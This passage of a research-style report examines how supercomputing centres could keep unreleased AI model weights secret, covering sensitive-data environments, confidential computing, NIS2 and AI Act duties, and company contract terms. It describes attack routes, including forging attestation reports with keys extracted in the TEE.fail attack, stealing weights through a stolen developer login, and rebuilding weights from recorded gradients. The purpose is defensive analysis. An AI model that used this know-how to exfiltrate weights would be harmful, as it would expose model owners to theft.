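CSC offers separate services for medical records and other data that it considers too sensitive for its supercomputers. According to Kielipankki, the services encrypt a project's files at upload, and only that project's virtual machines can read them. Users work through a remote desktop that requires multi-factor authentication. The virtual machines have no internet connection, and only the project's leader can export results.

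These rules would suit model weights better than medical records, because a dishonest member could photograph a patient's file on the screen but not 140 GB of numbers. Someone who stole a member's login would also need the project leader's account to get the weights out.

CSC manages the encryption keys, so administrators with very high privileges could in theory read the data. A project can add its own encryption, but then it can't easily share data with other projects and may lose the data if it loses the key.

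The services are a poor fit for training. Users can't easily install software, and Kielipankki rates the services as limited for heavy computation. The number of GPUs is unconfirmed. CSC is working on an easier link to Roihu, and later to LUMI, and wants Roihu to process the data "using encryption". It is unclear whether the data would stay encrypted while a job runs or only until it starts. This matters for training because the weights stay in the nodes' memory for months.

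LUMI also has an AI Factory, an EU-funded service centre for AI projects. The AI Factory's *D5.6 Guidelines for data governance* (2026) mentions sensitive-data environments for projects that come through EuroHPC or a national competition. The size of these environments and their rules for exporting data are unconfirmed. They are probably separate from LUMI's main GPU partition, since four months later Kielipankki still described LUMI as having no extra protections of its own.

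### Bristol's closed environment on Isambard-AI

*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed environment that the Bristol centre has built on the supercomputer itself. In this trusted research environment, the organisation responsible for the data controls who uses them and what leaves the environment.

Staff first reserve a group of nodes so that Slurm doesn't assign them to anyone else, then run the nodes with Kubernetes, a program that manages containers across many computers. Researchers stay in their own institution's secure environment, where approved people submit jobs. A relay passes the jobs to a cluster with no direct internet connection, and the results return to the home environment.

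Isambard-AI's network can attach a label to traffic, and its switches deliver data only between programs with the same label. The Bristol team tried and failed to eavesdrop on two containers by giving a third the same label. The separation added no measurable delay. Kubernetes added about 0.9 microseconds per message, which hardly matters for the large transfers in training.

The environment is still far from ready for a secret model. Jobs that use the fast network run with broad rights over their node, which, as Watson and colleagues admit, "undermines the intent of the isolation model". Encrypted storage is on the nodes' own disks, so a project gets more space only by taking more nodes. The largest test used a public 405B model to answer questions on two nodes with eight GPUs. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, and the Bristol team expects the biggest jobs to keep running under Slurm.

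The rest of Isambard's design also makes an intrusion harder to hide. Alam, Woods and colleagues explain in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) that no administrator account covers the whole system. Logs go to a separate cloud account, and an outside company watches for threats around the clock. Intruders who erased their traces on one machine, as in 2020, would also have to break into the cloud account to erase the logs there. Isambard is meant only for information classified as "Official", the lowest of the British government's three levels.

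### Virtual clusters on Alps

CSCS uses software to divide Alps into virtual clusters. Staff start a group of nodes with a minimal operating system, and another layer of software then installs the programs and settings that one community needs. Machine learning has its own platform. Staff move a node to another platform by changing its label and triggering a reconfiguration, so Coles and colleagues describe the boundary as "logical rather than physical".

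Virtual clusters can be large enough for any of the national models described earlier, and Apertus trained on one with up to 4,096 GPUs. But CSCS introduced them mainly to offer each community suitable software. A model team shares the machine learning platform with other AI researchers, and the platform's nodes can reach the internet. The platforms also share one high-speed network, and how strictly CSCS separates them in storage is unconfirmed.

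CSCS could probably use the same tools to build a real secure partition, by giving a model team its own platform with separate login nodes and no internet access. For a run like Apertus, the partition would need up to 38% of Alps's GPUs. The run occupied those GPUs anyway, so reserving them would add idle time only when the team stopped to fix a fault or used fewer GPUs.

| Environment | Who may enter | How data leave | GPUs | Room for a 70B training run? |
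|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC's Sensitive Data services | Project members, with a second factor | Only the project leader exports | Unconfirmed | Very unlikely |
| LUMI AI Factory | EuroHPC and national projects | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Trusted research environment on Isambard-AI | Approved researchers, through their institution's environment | Through a relay, back to that environment | 8 in the largest test | Not as tested |
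| Machine learning platform on Alps | Project members with signed keys | Open internet, with a monitoring firewall | Up to 4,096 for Apertus | Yes |

It is unconfirmed whether the Jülich, Barcelona and ABCI centres offer anything comparable.

### How confidential computing works

In all of these environments, an administrator with enough privileges, or an intruder who gains them, can still read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to keep both out. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a version that combines Intel processors with Nvidia GPUs and works in four steps.

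1. The user's program runs in a virtual machine. As the virtual machine starts, the processor records a fingerprint of the software it loads. The GPU checks its own software too. A small security processor inside it verifies the signatures on the GPU's control software before starting it, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).
2. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report on their state. A computer that the user controls, which can be anywhere, checks that the signatures lead back to Intel and Nvidia and that the fingerprint matches the expected software. This check is called attestation. Only after it succeeds should the user send the key that unlocks the weights and the training data.
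3. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, so someone with root on the host sees only scrambled data. The GPU's memory is inside the same sealed package as the GPU itself, and Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, follow Nvidia in treating it as safe from tampering.
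4. The processor and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other, because someone could tap the wires between them. In a computer with several GPUs, Nvidia's B200 GPUs also encrypt the traffic among themselves.

### Which machines could use it?

Lee and colleagues list the H100, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 as Nvidia GPUs that support confidential computing. MareNostrum 5 has H100s. ABCI 3.0 has the closely related H200, which likely supports it too, though this is unconfirmed.

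The GPU also needs a processor that can protect a virtual machine, such as one with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Neither is available on Alps, JUPITER and Isambard-AI, which use the GH200, a combination of an Nvidia GPU and an Arm-based Nvidia processor. It is unconfirmed whether Nvidia offers an equivalent. Nvidia's system does not work with LUMI's AMD GPUs, and it is also unconfirmed whether AMD has an equivalent for them.

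A centre needs more than suitable chips. Supercomputers normally run jobs directly on the hardware, without virtual machines. Alam and colleagues write that centres cannot easily use virtualisation for isolation when programs have to run at full speed across thousands of GPUs. None of these centres is known to offer confidential computing for training.

### What it costs

Calculations inside a GPU run at almost full speed in confidential mode. The slowdown comes from moving data between chips, so test results vary greatly with the workload.

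Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues' *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) both measured how fast a single H100 answers questions with confidential computing on. The first kept swapping models in and out of the GPU, so the computer had to encrypt the weights repeatedly. The second tested a 7B and a 30B model and reports a smaller loss of speed. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a 34–39% loss with standard software, but under 1% on a single GPU after they changed how the software copied data.

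Asad and Grunseid trained a 41B model on eight B200s. Each step took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode and 13.95 seconds without it.

Lee and colleagues had found far larger slowdowns a year earlier. Nvidia had not yet released a driver for encrypted training on several GPUs, so they wrote their own encryption programs for the GPU, which gave training times within 16% of those on one real H100. They then estimated the slowdown on four GPUs. It was worst for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion weights, which took almost 42 times as long per step. Bundling the data into larger packets reduced this to about three times as long.

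| Test | Hardware | Work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Answering questions while swapping models | Throughput 45–70% higher without it |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100 | Answering questions | Throughput down 17.7% and 21.1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | Answering questions, with improved software | Throughput down about 1.5–3% |
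| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training 41B and 43B models | Steps 11–13% longer, or 24% with 8-bit arithmetic |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, emulated | Training small models | Steps 8.7 times as long on average |

The B200 figures are the better guide for a large model on one computer because they come from real encrypted links between GPUs. The emulation may have been slower than Nvidia's encryption, and its language models calculated for only a short time between exchanges of data. But Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, so an independent replication would be useful.

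With 13% overhead, a training run of 6 million GPU-hours, like that of Apertus 70B, would need another 780,000. It would also be harder to debug, because in confidential mode Nvidia disables its tools for finding slow GPU code to avoid leaking data.

### A 70B run over 512 GPUs

Suppose a centre bought B200s and a team trained a 70B model on 512 of them, in 64 computers with eight GPUs each. Each computer holds a full copy of the model and the optimiser's data, which takes up 105 GB per GPU, and trains on different text from the others. The encryption covers all the links inside each computer.

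After each step, the computers have to combine their gradients, which are the corrections to the weights that each copy of the model has calculated. Normally a network card reads them directly from the GPU's memory, a technique *The Life of a Token* (2026) calls GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this, according to Asad and Grunseid, so the data have to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and from there to the other GPU.

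The encrypted channel between processor and GPU carries about 10 GB per second, because a single processor core does the encryption for each GPU. At 2 bytes per number, each GPU is responsible for 17.5 GB of gradients. In the usual method, where the GPUs pass pieces around a ring, it sends nearly twice that in every step. On a network as fast as Alps's, which carries 25 GB per second for each GPU, this would normally take

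35 GB ÷ 25 GB per second = 1.4 seconds,

but in confidential mode it would take at least

35 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 3.5 seconds.

If sending and receiving have to share the processor core, the time doubles. A whole step of the Apertus run took just under six seconds, so this would slow training considerably unless the program could do much of the sending and receiving while it calculates. Lee and colleagues found that such overlapping helped little in confidential mode. Neither they nor Asad and Grunseid measured a run across several computers.

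The encryption between processor and GPU also ends inside the virtual machine, so the training software has to encrypt the gradients again before they reach the network card. LUMI and Roihu do not encrypt traffic between compute nodes. On such a network, an intruder who had an earlier checkpoint and recorded all later gradients could in principle calculate the new weights.

A new standard called TDISP would let a network card join the protected area and read the GPU's memory directly again. Asad and Grunseid's system does not yet support TDISP.

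Checkpoints are easier to protect. They leave the protected area when the program writes them to Lustre, so the program would have to encrypt them first. Moving 105 GB out of each of eight GPUs takes about 10 seconds at 10 GB per second, a small delay if the team saves every 24 minutes, as the Apertus team did.

The team also has to decide where to keep the key. If the key is on the centre's own servers, the team has to trust the centre's administrators again, as with CSC's services. A server at the team's university could instead store the key, check each of the 64 computers and release the key automatically, even for jobs that start at night.

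Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is free of malicious code. If the key server accepted any job from a developer's account, an intruder with that account could submit a program that copied the weights out. To prevent this, the server would have to accept only approved versions of the training program, and the team would have to approve a new version after every code change. A malicious package inside an approved container would still pass the check.

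### Who still has to be trusted?

Asad and Grunseid write that the operator of such a machine can run a model "without being able to read or alter it", but they measured only the overhead of this protection and did not test the claim. Lee and colleagues use Nvidia's threat model, in which the attacker controls all the host's software and can tap the wires. This threat model excludes side-channel attacks, but Nvidia evidently considers them a real risk, because it restricts precise GPU timers in confidential mode to make them harder.

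The TEE.fail attack, which American researchers presented in October 2025, challenges these protections more directly. The researchers used a device costing less than $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Identical data at the same address always produced identical encrypted data, which let them recover the secret keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge the proof that a machine is protected, so that the user sends the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's system. The attack requires root and physical access to a server, which a centre's administrators have.

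An outsider could also buy a server, extract its signing key and use the key to forge attestation reports for a machine at the centre. The team's key server could prevent this by accepting reports only from processors it has registered in advance.

Confidential computing also replaces some of the trust in the hosting centre with trust in the manufacturers, because every check relies on their signatures. Outsiders can inspect the manufacturers' designs only partly. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* had to use Nvidia's patents to work out what some of the GPU's security components do. Having to trust these manufacturers may bother a government that paid for a national model partly to depend less on American companies.

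Confidential computing would still make attacks much harder for intruders like those of 2020, who worked over the network. Root access on a compute node would no longer let them read a job's memory, and they could not attach a device to the server remotely. They could still steal a developer's login, so the team would need strict rules on which programs receive the key.

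## What do cybersecurity laws require of these centres?

EU law now requires many organisations to manage their cybersecurity risks and to report serious break-ins within 24 hours, but research computing centres fit its categories badly. Jülich says the law applies to it, and CSC very probably falls under it too. Most university centres are exempt unless their government decides otherwise. The law sets no standard for protecting model weights. The EU's AI Act comes closer to doing so, but its security duty starts at a level of training compute that Apertus 70B did not reach.

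### Whom the NIS2 directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, sets minimum cybersecurity rules for organisations in certain sectors. A directive normally binds an organisation only through national law, which Article 41 required member states to adopt by 17 October 2024.

The directive covers research as a sector, but Article 6(41) limits research organisations to those whose "primary goal" is applied research or experimental development with a view to commercial use. It also excludes educational institutions, so a university with a supercomputer is outside the directive by default. Article 2(5) lets each country include educational institutions, "in particular where they carry out critical research activities".

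Article 2(1) also sets a size threshold at medium-sized organisations, which in EU terms means at least 50 employees, or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and balance sheet. All the hosting centres discussed here are well above this threshold.

A centre can also fall under the directive because of the services it provides. Annex I includes cloud computing providers, and Article 6(30) defines their service as "on-demand administration and broad remote access" to a pool of shareable computing resources. LUMI's users share a pool of computers remotely, but their access is not really on demand because they have to win an allocation and then wait in a queue. CSC, which houses and operates computing equipment for LUMI's owner, more closely fits the description of a data centre provider in Article 6(31).

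A centre's category affects how closely the authorities supervise it. Under Article 3, a data centre provider with more than 250 employees is an "essential" entity, and Article 32 lets the authorities subject it to random inspections and regular audits. A research organisation is normally an "important" entity whatever its size, and under Article 33 the authorities act only when they have evidence of a problem.

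### CSC, Jülich and Barcelona

CSC is a limited company owned by the Finnish state and Finland's higher education institutions. Finland's Cybersecurity Act (124/2025; Finlex, *Kyberturvallisuuslaki*, 2025) took effect on 8 April 2025 (Vauhkonen and Heiskanen, *Kyberturvallisuussääntely*, 2025). CSC mostly provides services to researchers, so it does not look like a research organisation as the NIS2 directive defines one. But it also runs commercial-style cloud services and Funet, the Finnish research network. GÉANT's *EU NIS2 Directive* lists network operations, cloud services and identity federations among the research network services that the directive covers. Providers of public communications networks are covered whatever their size, according to Traficom, the Finnish Transport and Communications Agency, although Funet may not count as public.

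CSC is thus very probably covered, but neither CSC nor a regulator appears to have confirmed this publicly. If it is, the duties should extend to LUMI, because Article 21(1) applies to all the systems that an organisation uses "for their operations or for the provision of their services", not only to the service that brought it under the law. Traficom's *Important information on the European Union Cybersecurity Directive (NIS2)* shows that Finland divides supervision among sector authorities, so the category CSC falls under would also determine who inspects it.

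In *Lausunto* (2023), its comments on the Finnish draft, CSC supported the narrowest scope the directive allows and supervision mainly after the fact. It also found the reporting duty too broad, because incidents that could in principle do harm might be very frequent, and proposed counting only those that would do so "with high probability". That would spare staff a lot of paperwork, but a centre that found an intruder's backdoor and no sign of damage could more easily leave it unreported. It is unconfirmed whether the final act includes the change. In *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 15/2025 vp* (2025), the Finnish parliament asked the communications ministry to report by 31 August 2026 on how the act was working.

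Forschungszentrum Jülich is also a limited company, owned by the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Much of its work is basic research, so it is debatable whether commercial use is its primary goal. Jülich nevertheless seems certain that NIS2 applies to it. In an August announcement of a public talk by the centre's security officer, Bierschenk (2024) wrote in *Wissenschaft online* that NIS2 would oblige Jülich to take strict precautions from autumn 2024, including keeping its systems constantly up to date.

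Germany's act implementing the NIS2 directive took effect only on 6 December 2025, according to Heuking's *Get ready* (2025). The registration portal was due to open a month later, according to National Law Review's *Germany Implements NIS2* (2025). The contents list in Lexmea's *BSI-Gesetz* (2025) places the duties in sections 28 to 48 of the new BSI Act (the BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity office) and the fines in section 65. A draft by the interior ministry, BMI (2023), used the directive's narrow definition of a research organisation. If the final act does too, Jülich's position may rest partly on its role as host of JUPITER.

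Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) is a public consortium of the Spanish government, the Catalan government and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia. Spain's government approved a draft NIS2 law in January 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether parliament has passed it. BSC is already covered by the National Security Scheme, set out in Royal Decree 311/2022, which applies to the whole public sector. The scheme sorts computer systems into basic, medium and high categories according to the harm an incident could cause. Medium and high systems need an audit at least every two years, while basic ones need only a self-assessment. MareNostrum 5's category is unconfirmed. If it is basic, the owner of an unreleased model would have to rely on BSC's self-assessment instead of an outside audit.

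### What a covered centre has to do

Article 21(2) lists ten minimum measures, including risk analysis, incident handling, backups, supplier security, vulnerability handling, encryption policies and access control. Article 21(1) requires them to be proportionate to the risk, the organisation's size and the cost. A centre could therefore justify a delay in updating a supercomputer's kernel if it had protected the machine another way in the meantime. Running a cluster on a frozen operating system, as Bath did in 2020, would be harder to justify.

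The list also includes multi-factor authentication, but only "within the entity" and "where appropriate". The first phrase may limit the measure to a centre's own staff. If so, LUMI could argue that it need not require a second factor from outside users who log in with ordinary SSH keys. An inspector might disagree, because attackers are more likely to get in through LUMI's thousands of outside users than through its staff.

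LUMI's shared management makes this harder to enforce. According to *Cyber Security Statement for LUMI* (Kaila, 2021), CSC secures the computing and storage platform, but the consortium's organisations and partners such as GÉANT share responsibility for identifying users. Under Article 26, an organisation normally answers to the authorities of its own country, so a Finnish inspector could examine CSC's servers but would need help from Belgian authorities to examine how the Belgian allocator admits users.

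Article 23(4) sets the deadlines for reporting a significant incident, which run from the moment the organisation becomes aware of it.

| Deadline | What the centre sends to the authorities |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | An early warning, including any suspicion of a malicious act or of effects in other countries |
| 72 hours | A first assessment of severity and impact, with any technical traces of the intruder |
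| One month after the 72-hour report | A final report with the likely cause, or a progress report if the incident continues |

Under Article 23(3), an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. When a centre reports an incident, Article 23(5) requires the authorities to reply within 24 hours where possible and to give advice on request. Reporting does not in itself increase the centre's liability.

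Article 34 requires the maximum fine for breaking these rules to be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important entities, whichever is higher in each case. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum only when turnover is above €500 million, so the fixed sum applies to most centres. If an essential entity ignores orders to fix its failings, Article 32(5) also lets the authorities seek to temporarily ban its chief executive from managing it.

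The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add an Article 23a to NIS2, creating a single entry point for incident reports, according to Hannes Snellman's *NIS 2 Directive*. This would help a centre that has to report the same break-in under both NIS2 and data protection law, but it would not change which centres have to report. It is unconfirmed whether the EU has adopted the proposal. Article 40 requires the Commission to review NIS2 by 17 October 2027.

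### What an ISO 27001 certificate proves

Centres often cite their ISO/IEC 27001 security certificates. An outside auditor grants one after checking that an organisation identifies its risks, chooses measures against them and keeps reviewing the result. The certificate covers only the activities within its stated scope.

According to CSC's *Security, privacy, data policy, AI Policy and open source policy*, its certificate covers data centre operations, the cloud services cPouta and ePouta, Funet and several other services at its sites in Espoo and Kajaani. The list does not name LUMI, which is in Kajaani, so the certificate probably covers the building and how CSC runs it, but may not cover the login nodes or the file system that holds a model's checkpoints. In 2021 Kaila wrote only that LUMI's hosting operations "aim to comply" with the standard. In February 2026 the LUMI AI Factory described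 its security controls as "ISO/IEC 27001-aligned" and promised "NIS2 alignment", neither of which is a certificate.

CSC's head of security is strict about this difference. In *Adapting to the NIS 2 directive*, Kaila (2024) told network engineers that a trusted third party should verify compliance, and that even a certificate does not ensure the absence of security problems. The Leibniz centre near Munich had been certified for about a year when intruders forced it offline in 2020. Forschungszentrum Jülich also works to the standard, judging by its job advertisement for someone to maintain its security management system, but it is unconfirmed whether it has a certificate.

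Kaila matched NIS2's main requirements to sections of ISO 27001 and found a strong overlap, so a certified centre has already done much of the work needed to comply. In its *Feedback on the Commission’s proposal concerning the review of the NIS Directive*, CSC had asked the Commission to endorse ISO 27001 in the directive, but Article 25 of the final text only encourages the use of European and international standards.

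### Switzerland and Japan

Switzerland is outside the EU and has a simpler reporting rule. Since April 2025, its Information Security Act has required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of discovering them. The act counts universities as critical infrastructure, and CSCS is a unit of ETH Zurich, so the duty should cover an attack on Alps.

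The Swiss test for a reportable attack suits model weights better than the EU's, because an attack that leads to a leak of information qualifies even if no one can show considerable damage. However, the duty covers only reporting, not how CSCS secures Alps.

In Japan, AIST is a national research and development agency, a public body that the government sets up and funds but does not run directly. Under the Basic Act on Cybersecurity, such agencies must follow common security standards written for government ministries, and the government can audit them. AIST's duties come from its legal form, as BSC's do in Spain, and apply whether or not its research is commercial. AIST's deadline for reporting incidents and how the standards apply to outside users of ABCI are unconfirmed.

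| Centre | Legal form | Main rules | Does the law apply? | First incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC (LUMI) | State and university-owned company | Cybersecurity Act, since April 2025 | Very probably | 24 hours |
| Jülich (JUPITER) | Company owned by federal and state governments | BSI Act, new version since December 2025 | Yes, according to Jülich | 24 hours |
| BSC (MareNostrum 5) | Public consortium | National Security Scheme, since 2022 | Yes; NIS2 law unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
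| CSCS (Alps) | Unit of ETH Zurich | Information Security Act, reporting since April 2025 | Yes, as part of a university | 24 hours |
| AIST (ABCI) | National research agency | Basic Act on Cybersecurity | Yes, as a public agency | Unconfirmed |

### May 2020 under today's rules

If the intrusions of May 2020 happened again, Jülich would have to send the BSI an early warning within a day, because shutting down three supercomputers is clearly a severe disruption. Under Article 23(6), the German authorities would then inform the other affected member states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In 2020 Jülich's warning reached Edinburgh through two offices of a computer manufacturer. Britain is outside the EU, so this notification would not automatically include Edinburgh, although Article 10(7) allows national response teams to share information with countries outside the EU.

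The law would not cover many other centres. Most of the German machines that went offline that week belonged to universities or to institutions that are partly universities. Under the directive's default, they would not have to report incidents unless state law or another category covered them. This is a serious gap, because university clusters were as useful to the intruders for collecting SSH keys as national ones.

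If a covered EU centre had gone through the same events as Bath, its deadlines would have run from 15:07 on Wednesday 13 May, when the team agreed that the cluster was compromised. The early warning would have been due by 15:07 on Thursday, the fuller notification by the same time on Saturday, and the final report by mid-June. An authority might instead argue that the centre became aware on Tuesday night, when it drafted an email about intruders on the cluster, and the early warning would then have been due late on Wednesday. The deadlines run only from when the centre knows, so they do not cover the months in which intruders may have gone unnoticed.

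The final report must describe the type of threat or the likely root cause. The British centres could have offered only a guess about how the intruders gained root access. The report would go to the authorities, not to administrators at other centres. Article 23(7) allows, but does not require, an authority to inform the public or order the centre to do so.

Users would probably learn more. Under Article 23(2), a covered centre must tell users who may be affected by a significant threat what they can do about it. In 2020, that advice would have been to replace their SSH keys.

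### Would stolen weights count?

NIS2 protects services and data in general and contains no rules for model weights. The authorities worry most about attacks that disrupt services, whereas a thief could copy a 140 GB file of weights without interrupting anything. An expert statement published by the Bundestag describes ransomware as still the greatest threat and reports that an attack on one IT provider in October 2023 hit more than 70 municipal customers.

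Such a theft would be significant under Article 23(3) only if it could cause someone considerable damage. If the model's developers planned to publish it two months later, the centre could reasonably decide that the theft wasn't significant. If a company planned to sell access to the model for years, the damage would be obvious, but only if the centre knew about that plan. Centres that count as cloud providers face a stricter test, because the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 treats a suspected malicious breach of the confidentiality of customers' data as significant in itself. Whether a centre counts as a cloud provider could therefore determine whether anyone outside it hears about a stolen model.

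The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mentions models directly. Article 55 requires the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under Article 51, the law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so Apertus 70B needed about

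6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or 63% of the threshold. A model of about 111 billion weights would cross it if it trained on the same amount of text. That is within reach of these machines. At the efficiency of the Apertus run, it would take about 9.5 million GPU-hours, and OpenEuroLLM has more than 11 million, though spread over four machines and many models.

For such a model, the duty would bind the developer, not the hosting centre, even though the centre controls most of the infrastructure. BSC trains its own models on its own machine and could meet the whole duty itself. A consortium training on LUMI would have to rely on CSC's terms or persuade CSC to agree to more. Publishing the weights would not exempt the developer, but the weights would no longer be secret, so the duty would matter mostly before release. Article 2(8) exempts research and development before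 a model goes on the market, and nobody has tested how that exemption fits with a duty to protect a model still in training.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 adds some detail. Developers who sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. They must also report serious breaches, including the theft of model weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days.

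## What do companies that train there ask for, and what do they get?

A company that trains a model on LUMI or ABCI normally owns the result and can usually arrange to keep it private. Small AI firms can get time on European machines for free. Neither centre guarantees that its machine will be available. If someone steals the model, LUMI accepts no liability, and ABCI's operator pays only if it caused the incident deliberately.

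### Joint projects and paid use

LUMI reserves up to 20% of its capacity for European industry, according to *LUMI for Business*, an older set of CSC slides by Lappalainen. A company can run a joint project with a Finnish university or research institute, which leads the project. The time is free if the partners publish the results. A company working alone pays the market price, to CSC for time from Finland's share or to EuroHPC for time from the European share. Business Finland, the state funding agency, offered start-ups and small firms computing grants worth €20,000–80,000 and covered 40% of the cost for larger firms.

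The joint route is a poor fit for a secret model even before anyone publishes anything, because the academic partner would lead the project and decide who joins it, and therefore who can copy the checkpoints.

Kyushu University in southern Japan charges companies twice as much to use its supercomputer, Genkai, if they don't publish their results. The fee is 2,000 yen per 1,000 points of computing time if they publish and 4,000 yen if they don't, according to the university's fee list. Academic users pay 1,000 yen.

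Any company registered in Japan can apply to use ABCI. Its "Development Acceleration Use" requires a review by AIST and the operating company AIST Solutions. This program was open only to companies in a legal category for smaller businesses until ABCI's *Changes to Application Requirements for Development Acceleration Use* (2025) removed that condition. Since April 2024, companies that do joint research with AIST have come under the general agreement instead of signing a separate one, according to ABCI's *Agreements & Terms of Use*.

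### Free time through the AI Factories

In April 2025, EuroHPC opened a new way to get computing time, through AI Factories like the one at LUMI. Small and medium-sized AI firms, including start-ups, get time for free, and other companies can buy it, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. The table combines LUMI's summary with EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and *AI Factories Access Calls*.

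| Access mode | GPU-hours | Longest allocation | How quickly a firm gets an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small amounts, for beginners | Unconfirmed | Access within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 | 3 months | Approval within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 | 1 year | After one of two cut-off dates a month |

The Fast Lane limit of 50,000 GPU-hours is small for a language model. Spread over three months, it would keep about 23 GPUs running around the clock. At the efficiency of the Apertus run, it would train a 7B model on about 1.25 trillion tokens, a twelfth of what Apertus was trained on. That is plenty for adapting an existing model to a company's needs, but a firm would need Large Scale access to build something like the national models from scratch.

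EuroHPC JU (2025) allows AI companies up to 30% of its share of computing time. EuroHPC controls half of LUMI, so companies could get up to 15% of the machine this way if the limit were applied evenly across its supercomputers. Start-ups that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council, an EU funding body, skip the evaluation and get priority.

Larger companies can get free computing time by joining a research project funded by the EU's Horizon Europe or Digital Europe programmes. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) lists two more deadlines this year, on 30 October and 11 December.

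### Companies that have trained models

Lappalainen gives three examples of Finnish firms that used CSC's help or computers. Speechly, a start-up that makes voice interfaces, cut the word error rate of its speech recognition model by almost 60% in nine months. Groke Technologies trained models to recognise ships and buoys from a vessel. Disior, which makes software for treating bone fractures, optimised jaw reconstructions about ten times faster than before. These are CSC's own success stories, and they leave out what the firms paid and whether they released anything. All three firms sell software, so they had a reason to keep their models private.

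The language-model companies known to have used these machines have released models. Tilde trained TildeOpen on LUMI after winning GPU time in a 2024 EU competition, whose winners were expected to publish either their models or their findings. Silo AI, a Finnish company that AMD has since bought, developed Poro on LUMI with researchers at the University of Turku and released the weights. In Japan, Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-13B on ABCI in 2023 under an AIST programme that supported companies building language models, and published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use.

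It is unclear how often companies train secret models there, because outsiders hear about a model mainly when its developer releases it. A firm that paid the full price and kept the model's weights private might appear only as a name in a list of projects.

### Ownership and publicity

Under LUMI's general terms, approved in February 2026, users own all their content. They must release research results publicly, "preferably for peer review", unless a contract for industrial or commercial use provides otherwise, so a company can keep its model secret if its contract allows it.

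It is less clear whether a start-up with a free AI Factory award must publish its results. EuroHPC JU says that users of the AI Factories commit to acknowledging the computing time in related publications, contributing to dissemination events and submitting a report. None of these commitments requires them to release a model. But the award may not count as a contract for industrial use under LUMI's terms, in which case LUMI's rule on publishing results would apply. A start-up that plans to sell its model should get a written exemption before it uploads anything.

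A company should also ask who will read its report. For an earlier call, EuroHPC JU (2024) required a final report, including results, within three months of the end of the allocation. It is unconfirmed whether the AI Factory reports follow the same template or become public.

A company that uses LUMI cannot count on keeping that secret, even with a private contract. LUMI may publish each user's name and organisation, along with the project's name, description and use of resources. Even if the firm kept its project description vague, a competitor who saw that it had used 600,000 GPU-hours could guess that it was training a model of roughly 7B parameters on a very large text collection, or a bigger model on less text.

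ABCI's rules suit a secretive company better. Under the November 2024 version (ABCI, 2024), users own the intellectual property they create unless staff of AIST or AIST Solutions helped create it, and they have no duty to publish. If they do write a paper, they must mention ABCI, and they must inform AIST Solutions before announcing at a conference or in a press release that they used the machine. Applicants must describe their purpose but can normally leave out trade secrets. ABCI (2026) announced a revision from 23 March 2026, which may have changed these rules.

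### What staff may look at

Under LUMI's terms, "The User gives LUMI the right to access Content" to keep the service available, working well and secure. This covers automated monitoring for intruders, backups, moving files and reproducing faults. If a training job keeps crashing, reproducing the fault could mean loading its latest checkpoint. LUMI promises to protect the confidentiality of content "as permitted by law", but users must check whether the service is secure enough for what they store on it. CSC's advice about very sensitive data also gives companies fair warning about keeping secret models on LUMI.

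ABCI's operator makes a firmer commitment. Its staff do not view users' data, including trained models, without the company's explicit consent. There are two exceptions. Staff may share data with AIST or a contractor when running the service requires it, and they may hand data over if a court or government agency orders it, in which case AIST Solutions must tell the company.

The commitment does not cover information about the files. The operator can see their sizes and dates, the types of program a company runs and how heavily it uses the GPUs. The size of a weights file alone would show roughly how big the model is. The operator may also publish these data after removing anything that identifies the user.

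The ABCI operator's promise not to look at users' data may lapse before it deletes a company's files. Contracts normally end on 30 March, but the operator does not delete the files until the end of September, and the promise is not on the list of clauses that remain in force after the contract. A separate confidentiality clause lasts another five years, but it excludes data stored on the machine. A court might well decide that the promise applies for as long as the operator holds the files, but it would be simpler for the company to delete them before the contract ends.

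### Who pays after a break-in

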